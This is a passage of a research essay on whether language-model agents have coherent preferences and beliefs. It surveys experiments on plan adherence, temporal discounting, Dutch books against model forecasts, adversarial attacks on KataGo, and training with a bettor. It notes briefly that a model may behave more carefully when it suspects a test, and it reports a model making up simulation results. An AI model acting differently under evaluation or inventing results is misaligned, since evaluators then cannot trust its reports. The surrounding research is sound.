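Random sampling is a bigger problem, because two runs of the same task may differ anyway. To measure how much, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as searching email and scheduling meetings, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models used the sampling setting most providers use by default. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the details passed to them, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. When runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. A difference between instruction and arrival therefore counts as evidence only if it is larger than the difference between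 two sets of runs under the same condition.

Sampling can even produce what looks like a systematic violation. For example, an expected-utility maximiser that prefers the 3,000 might answer with some noise, so that it takes the cash 73% of the time in the fresh choice. In the menu, every chance of winning is a quarter as large, which makes the gap in expected utility a quarter as large too. Under a standard model of noise, the agent then picks the 3,000 option 56% of the time. If an experimenter pairs one answer from each choice, 32% of the pairs will show the agent taking the cash and then the 0.20 chance of 4,000, while 15% will show the reverse. The agent would appear to share the ticket holder's preferences even though it doesn't. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) identifies this bias in the usual test of independence.

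The comparison between arrival and fresh choice avoids this problem because the agent faces identical options in both. For the other comparisons, the experimenter can vary the cash offer to find the agent's switching point, the sum at which it sells half the time. If noise pushes answers equally in both directions, a coherent agent has the same switching point in every setting. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points near an even split takes about 400 runs per setting, which is practical with a model.

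The model may also recognise the experiment. The 3,000 and 4,000 gambles appear in many textbooks, along with the answers people give and the answers theorists recommend, and a model could repeat either set without any preference of its own. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, which studies a related paradox, raises this possibility for its own results and proposes tests with less familiar gambles. An experimenter could use 2,870 and 3,940, or replace the ticket with a supply contract that the agent manages as part of a longer job. Even then, an agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would in normal use, and asking it afterwards whether it suspected a test is not a reliable check.

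### Choices between unfinished runs

Some experimenters may prefer to interrupt an agent and ask which of two unfinished runs it would rather continue. The answer depends on both what the agent wants and what it expects to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) studied this problem for the case where people compare short stretches of an AI system's behaviour so that the system can learn their goals.

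In one example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. Run A has a penalty of 1 and ends at the left edge of a grid. Run B has a penalty of 2 but makes progress towards the treasure. Two people with this same goal can prefer different runs only because they disagree about how the grid works. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B, while someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, prefers A.

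Marklund and Van Roy compare three formulas for the score that a person implicitly gives an unfinished run:

- Partial return adds up the rewards so far. It always favours A, whatever the person believes.
- Cumulative advantage adds up how close each action came to the best one available. It allows for beliefs, but if the person is wrong about the grid, a system that knows better may conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake.
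- Bootstrapped return adds the rewards so far to V, the person's estimate of the reward still to come from the point where the run stopped. V can be wrong without distorting the rewards that the system infers.

They prove that, under two axioms, some reward function r together with some V always fits a person's choices between unfinished runs, and that any r that fits also ranks complete futures correctly. The first axiom is that the person's preferences over complete futures fit a sum of rewards. The second is that the person compares runs by imagining how each would continue, using a single picture of the future in which the starting point stops mattering in the long run.

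In the ticket game, the uncertain continuation includes the agent's own later choice. An experimenter could stop two runs just before the first draw, one where the agent has paid 10 for the seal and one where it has declined, and ask which the agent prefers. The sophisticated holder prefers the first, despite having lost 10, because it expects that it would sell an unsealed ticket. The naive holder prefers the second because it expects to hold the ticket without a seal. Both rank the final prospects the same way, so an experimenter who read their answers as preferences would wrongly conclude that the sophisticated holder likes paying for seals.

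Marklund and Van Roy's method cannot settle whether an agent is coherent, because its first axiom assumes much of what the experimenter wants to test. The ticket holder's ranking of prospects violates independence, so no sum of rewards can represent it. A simpler precaution is to ask the agent only about options for which it can see every possible ending.

### Twenty chances to take the smaller reward

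*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports the largest multi-step experiment with a fixed reward structure. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which children could eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. An agent has 20 steps. At each step it can claim a reward of 1, which ends the game, or wait. If it waits through all 20, it receives 2. The researchers ran the game 84,540 times on eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-3.1, all far behind the strongest systems of late 2026. They varied whether the agent saw what others were doing, whether it had to question itself before acting, and what character it played.

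Averaged over these conditions, 17.6% of agents claimed early, and 6.2% did so at the first step. Claiming at the first step can be coherent, because an agent that discounts the future steeply enough should take the 1 immediately. But an agent that was right to wait at the first step has even more reason to wait at the tenth, because the 2 is closer. This holds for a constant discount factor, hyperbolic discounting and a fixed penalty per step of waiting, so under any of these an agent should either take the 1 immediately or wait for the 2.

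The roughly 11% of agents that waited and then claimed therefore need another explanation. Sampling could be the cause, since a 0.7% chance of claiming at each later step would add up to about 11%. But a constant error rate does not fit every model, because Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small tended to claim either early or late in the game. The reasons agents gave also changed between the start and the end of the game. The share citing impulse or craving fell from 43% to 16%, and the share citing fatigue rose to 20%. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing how people write about self-control, since a model does not get tired of waiting.

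The assigned character mattered far more than the other conditions. Playing a child multiplied the odds of claiming a marshmallow at a given step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing an older person multiplied them by 5.60. Seeing what others did had almost no effect on the rate of claiming, and requiring agents to question themselves slightly increased it. An agent told to act like a child who craves marshmallows may be following instructions when it claims one, so many of these early claims are poor evidence of incoherence.

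In this procedure, agents choose an action at each step but never state a plan at the start. The results can therefore show that agents stop waiting, but not that they depart from what they had intended.

### Plans that agents declare and then leave

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents choose one of four ways of planning (a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a division into subgoals, or a search through several candidate plans) and write out the steps. The agents then worked in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result, with the plan in their context but nothing to enforce it. A program checked whether they carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

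| Type of task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

Runs with longer plans kept the declared structure much less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept it in 73% of runs with the shortest plans and 6% of runs with plans of more than ten steps. Some decline is inevitable, because a run fails the check if the agent misses even one step.

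The gap between plan and action is large, but it doesn't measure dynamic inconsistency. An agent that plans to look for a key in a drawer and then sees it on the table has a good reason not to open the drawer. The agents wrote their plans before seeing most of what they would encounter, so changed beliefs could explain many of the departures. The check also concerns the order of steps, which an agent can change without changing its preferences.

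Some evidence suggests that the departures were not all improvements. When Oota and colleagues replaced the ordinary loop with programs built to carry out each kind of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. But the best mode on the household tasks was search, which executes several plans and keeps the most promising run, so part of the gain may come from having more than one attempt. For every model and type of task, letting the agent choose a mode also did worse than always using the best single mode.

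### Patience in questionnaires and in games

Other studies measure how models weigh the present against the future without giving them a plan to keep. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire about smaller and larger sums at different dates. The models' discount rates were below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013. If these are daily rates in the hyperbolic formula, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a person and at least $87 to a model.

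The same researchers then offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline by which the money was needed. In the cases they scored, only the six-month payment could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B still picked the ten-year payment 47–53% of the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A model that ignores the order of events in a single question is unlikely to reason backwards through a decision tree, so this kind of question is a useful check before any sequential test.

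Patience also depends on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) studied models in money-sharing games and a simulated job search, and also found that the models' preferences could be changed. A sentence added between two choices might therefore make an agent abandon a plan to wait.

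Preferences measured in questionnaires may not carry over to longer tasks. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 15 standard questionnaires measuring concern for themselves, for others, for equality and for the environment, and then had them play three games in which these concerns conflict. A player who takes too much from a shared resource may care little about the others, or may not be looking beyond the present round, so the researchers estimated each model's values together with how much it discounted later rewards, how likely it was to look only one step ahead, and how random its choices were. The questionnaire results did not consistently predict how the models played. Estimates from one game did help to predict play in the others, which suggests that the models had fairly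 stable tendencies that the questionnaires missed.

An earlier audit by Puutio and Do is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 1,600 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, a smaller GPT model and DeepSeek, and reported violations of time consistency in 34% of cases and of sequential rationality in 32%. The time-consistency test used hyperbolic-discounting tasks, but a hyperbolic pattern alone doesn't show that a model abandons its plans. The sequential-rationality test counted cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma as a violation because each player earns more by defecting. But a model whose goals include the other player's earnings can cooperate there without being inconsistent.

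### Comparisons still missing for language models

Nobody appears to have run the ticket experiment's central comparisons on a language model. A limited search found no study that compares the plan a model makes before a draw with the choice it makes afterward, when the odds are known throughout. It also found no study that gives a model the same remaining decision tree after different histories, or that compares a tree with the equivalent one-shot menu of plans. Oota and colleagues come closest to the first comparison, but their agents learn new facts as they work.

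Cost is not the obstacle, since four settings with 400 runs each would take 1,600 short conversations, the same number as the answers Puutio and Do collected. Adding versions with a different cash offer, an unfamiliar story and a control for the agent's own writing would multiply that number, but the total would still be far smaller than in the marshmallow experiment.

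## Whether models are exploited and whether training repairs it

Exploitation can push a trained agent towards coherence only if the agent loses something to someone's bets or trades and the loss affects its training. Most of the evidence on language models concerns how much they could lose if someone bet against them. A bettor can calculate this potential loss from a model's answers alone, without running anything like the ticket experiment.

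### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against the probabilities given by 15 models. They picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. Each model received a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and estimated the probability that the next day's return, z, would fall in a given range. Cutting the scale at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. In the basic version, each question went to a separate session, as if different users were asking. With all its variations, the study collected 365,100 answers.

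In one case the model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. If each probability sets the price of a contract that pays $100 when the return falls in that range, a bettor can buy both narrow contracts from the model and sell it the wide one.

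| Next day's return | Bought for $40.00: −1 to 0 | Bought for $38.33: 0 to 1 | Sold for $81.67: −1 to 1 | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +60.00 | −38.33 | −18.33 | 3.34 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −40.00 | +61.67 | −18.33 | 3.34 |
| Anywhere else | −40.00 | −38.33 | +81.67 | 3.34 |

The stakes come to $300, so the guaranteed profit is 0.0111 per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar had a computer search for the best combination of bets over all the events at once. If the search finds no guaranteed profit, the answers fit some probability distribution.

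The same number also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising each narrow probability by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the narrow ones add up to the wide one, and no smaller adjustment achieves this. A profit of 0.20 therefore means that every coherent forecast differs from at least one of the model's answers by 20 percentage points or more.

Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between, giving less coherent forecasts than GPT-OSS-120B despite being much newer. Every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how long each one reasoned.

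Accuracy varied far less than profits, which differed by a factor of about 100. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), and the scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by accuracy and by profit nearly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. This fits the idea that training for accuracy also improves coherence, but general ability could explain both. A forecaster can also be coherent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

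Random sampling, which Goldstein's architectural argument might suggest as the cause, explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistencies, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes. Averaging the passes reduced the profit only modestly.

Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can raise this profit but cannot lower it, because a bettor can ignore the new ones. So they also compared sets of equal size, each with four simple events and four joint ones. In a linked set, the joint events split one simple event into all its parts, such as a sharp rise in stock A combined with each of the four ranges for stock B. In a dispersed set, each joint event belonged to a different simple event. The profit was higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010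 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar inserted short notes from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some raised the profit about tenfold. The worst were a note in which the person admitted to not being an expert but gave a gut feeling of around 70%, and one that expressed optimism. A hint of 70% could do this by raising the model's probabilities for both an event and its opposite, so that they add up to more than 1. Some information that looked useful also increased incoherence, including a news headline about the company and instructions for making the forecast, but a count of past returns in each range reduced it.

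Nobody placed any of these bets. The profits measure inconsistency, and a real bettor could collect them only if the model's owner agreed to buy and sell at every stated probability. The owner could refuse, but the model would still be incoherent. In the example, the owner could eliminate the $3.34 profit by charging $1.12 more than the stated price when selling a contract and paying $1.12 less when buying one. The same protection for Mistral Small 3.2 would require a margin of about $20 per contract, and few customers would want to trade on those terms.

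Like all Dutch books, these bets test only the models' beliefs, not their preferences.

### The same questions in one conversation

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. The model can evidently make its forecasts consistent when it sees the related questions together.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast using questions about future events. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

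- An event's possible outcomes must have probabilities that add up to 1.
- A broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it contains. A film can't be more likely to score 95% with critics than to score at least 90%.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When each question had its own chat, a bettor could exploit more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, the share of exploitable scenarios fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This fits Goldstein's suggestion that an agent confined to one conversation may be coherent even if the model as a whole is not.

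### Repairing the answers afterwards

In 2025, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper studied preferences as well as beliefs. According to *Revealed Rationality*, they showed that language models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences are directly exploitable, by constructing Dutch books against the probabilities and money pumps against the preferences. Their repair corrects the model's outputs after it has produced them, which can protect the owner's money but leaves the model's dispositions unchanged. An owner who can correct the outputs has less reason to retrain the model.

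One way to repair incoherent probabilities is to replace them with the nearest coherent set. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known proof that this lowers the total squared error whatever turns out to be true. In the stock example, the corrected probabilities are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, and the total squared error of the three forecasts falls by about 0.0004 in every possible case.

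A lower squared error doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.45, lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605, but both probabilities are now below 0.5, so the model gets the claim wrong in both wordings instead of one. When Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's answers to 412 factual claims, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% where the correction reconciled a claim with its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% where it reconciled two wordings.

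### A coherent goal and a reliable defeat

*There are no coherence theorems* describes the standard argument as assuming that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Go programs show that a serious weakness can survive for a long time in a very strong system. KataGo plans by searching with a learned value function, as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though not by playing Go well. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The trick also worked against other top programs, and people could learn it.

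KataGo lost these games because it misjudged certain positions. It preferred winning to losing throughout, which is about as simple and coherent as a goal can be, so making its preferences more coherent would not have helped.

In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and others tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-built examples of the losing positions, repeated rounds of training against fresh adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

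This is the clearest case of a trained planner facing real pressure from exploitation, and that pressure went toward correcting particular errors of judgment. It also supports Bales's worry that full immunity could require more than it is worth. An adversary that can play endless games against a copy of its target looks for the weakness it can exploit most profitably. If that weakness is a preference cycle, training against the adversary should help to remove it. Otherwise, the agent can lose, be retrained and lose again while any incoherence in its preferences remains.

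### What ordinary training already rewards

Training can penalise incoherence without any exploiter, because incoherent forecasts score worse than they need to. The penalty grows with the square of the inconsistency, so an inconsistency ten times as large as the one in the stock example would carry a penalty a hundred times as large, about 0.037 in total squared error. Training on forecast scores should therefore remove large contradictions fairly quickly and leave small ones almost unchanged. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues whose results are consistent with this. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on how real events turned out, and its forecasts became harder to exploit even though they had not trained it for consistency.

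Tasks that require an agent to learn as it goes create a similar pressure. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions and classify invented proteins by choosing experiments, then compared them with an agent that updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent on the simpler protein task. A harder version required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but matched the Bayesian agent once it could run Python. Rewarding success at these tasks would also reward sound updating, because bad updating led the models to choose worse experiments.

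Such pressure depends on which answers the training scores. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on true and false statements about the world. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but its answers became less coherent on transitivity questions, which the training had not covered. In these questions, if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A must be larger than C. The guaranteed profit on them rose from 0.004 to 0.020, which is still small.

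Dragonevskiy also gives a mathematical reason to expect models to contradict themselves across contexts. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it, and they tend to write in different styles. If a passage in the first style has a 60% chance of being by the first author, a perfect predictor of the text gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in that style and, by the same reasoning, 0.4 in the second. A bettor can buy at 0.4 in one style, sell at 0.6 in the other, and make 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More text and a larger model only bring the predictions closer to these inconsistent probabilities.

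Both probabilities are correct as descriptions of the text, because style is evidence of who is writing. They become a problem when a user asks whether the claim is true, because the answer then depends on the style of the question. This explanation attributes the problem to the training objective, whereas Goldstein attributed it to how language models produce text. The proof covers only training that imitates text. If later training rewards the true answer in both styles, the two probabilities will move closer together.

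Ordinary training pushes models somewhat towards coherence where contradictions lower the score on a task. It does very little to make answers coherent across separate conversations, because it usually scores each answer by itself. Developers who want a model to give compatible answers to different users will probably have to add something that compares those answers.

### Adding a bookmaker to the training

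At each training step in Dragonevskiy's method, a program finds the most profitable pair of bets against the model, and the model's penalty is the bettor's profit. Some pairs are bets on a statement and its negation. Others are bets on the same statement in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

The bettor alone was not enough in the first attempt, and half of the runs collapsed. Some models gave every statement a probability near 0.5, which a bettor can't exploit but users would not want. Others gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but no longer matched the facts. In the second attempt, Dragonevskiy also scored the model's probabilities against statements of known truth. The table compares the average of ten runs with the penalty and the score, the average of ten runs of ordinary task training, and the original model. The first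 three rows are guaranteed profits.

| Measure | Original model | Task training only | With bettor and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement against its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Same statement in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, not trained directly | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

On average, accuracy did not fall as coherence improved, and eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. In a further test, training kept the scoring against known facts but left out the bettor. The profit from negations fell to 0.118, so the scoring accounts for part of the improvement there. But the profit from comparing two formats stayed at 0.137, no better than after ordinary training, and fell only when training included the bettor.

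The repair also partly carried over to new wording. In a second model, Phi-3.5, the bettor's profit on negations in an unfamiliar phrasing was 0.005 after the full training, compared with 0.126 after task training alone. With the familiar phrasing, the profit was practically zero. In a separate experiment on the small Qwen model, Dragonevskiy replaced the exact bettor with a small neural network that had to learn which bets to make. Offered a mix of genuine opportunities and decoys, the network learned to place 75% of its budget on the genuine ones. This matters for wider use because nobody can list in advance every pair of questions that should agree.

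Larger models were less stable. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed on factual questions, although a small follow-up found settings that avoided this. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model looked nearly coherent within a single format, but it was almost certain of most of its answers. Dragonevskiy attributes part of its apparent coherence to this overconfidence. Judging a model only by how little a bettor could win from it would reward such overconfidence.

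All of this training concerned short template sentences and the models' beliefs. For preferences, *Revealed Rationality* suggests penalties that training could use, but reports no training runs. One such penalty is the amount of money an exploiter could extract from the model. An example is the model that spent $10 on each of two baskets of apples and pears when the other basket cost $8. A trader could buy each basket for $8 and sell it to the model for $10, making $4 on $20 of sales. But this amount can jump when the model's choices change only slightly, which makes it awkward to use as a training signal.

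### Teaching models to act on their own probabilities

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained small models to combine beliefs with stated costs. In one of their cases, a university must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least

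100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 0.091.

The researchers first asked each model for the probability without mentioning any costs. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence along with the costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. A model can be incoherent here either by changing its probability because the stakes have changed or by choosing an action that its own probability does not support.

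When the six models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Those probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 once costs appeared, beyond what random sampling would explain. Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on its own earlier probability, averaged over five answers, and the action that was best given that probability. They never told the model whether the student had dropped out, because they wanted its action to match its belief even if the belief was wrong.

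Training on short answers reduced both kinds of error in every model. How well the improvement carried over depended on what was new:

- On new subject areas, the rate of contradictory decisions stayed within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones for five of the six models. Shifts in probability were two to three times as large as on familiar subjects, but still smaller than before training.
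- On new ways of presenting the costs, such as bets or insurance when training had included nothing similar, 16% to 43% of decisions were still contradictory. Shifts in probability hardly increased.

Training the models to write out the calculation worked better when the presentation was familiar, and in those cases the three strongest models contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time. But on wholly unfamiliar presentations, three of the six trained models did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason step by step. This weakness matters for resisting exploitation because an exploiter can choose how to word an offer.

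Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some cases with irrelevant details of the same length. No action is justified unless both costs are known. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases, and training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. Models that learned this skill were worse at deciding complete cases than models trained only on complete cases. For five of the six models, the best arrangement used two trained versions, one to check whether both costs were present and the other to decide.

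Every decision in the study was a single choice between two actions, and the prompt supplied the costs. The training taught the models to act on someone else's utilities. A model could learn to do that perfectly and still make cyclic choices when asked for its own preferences.
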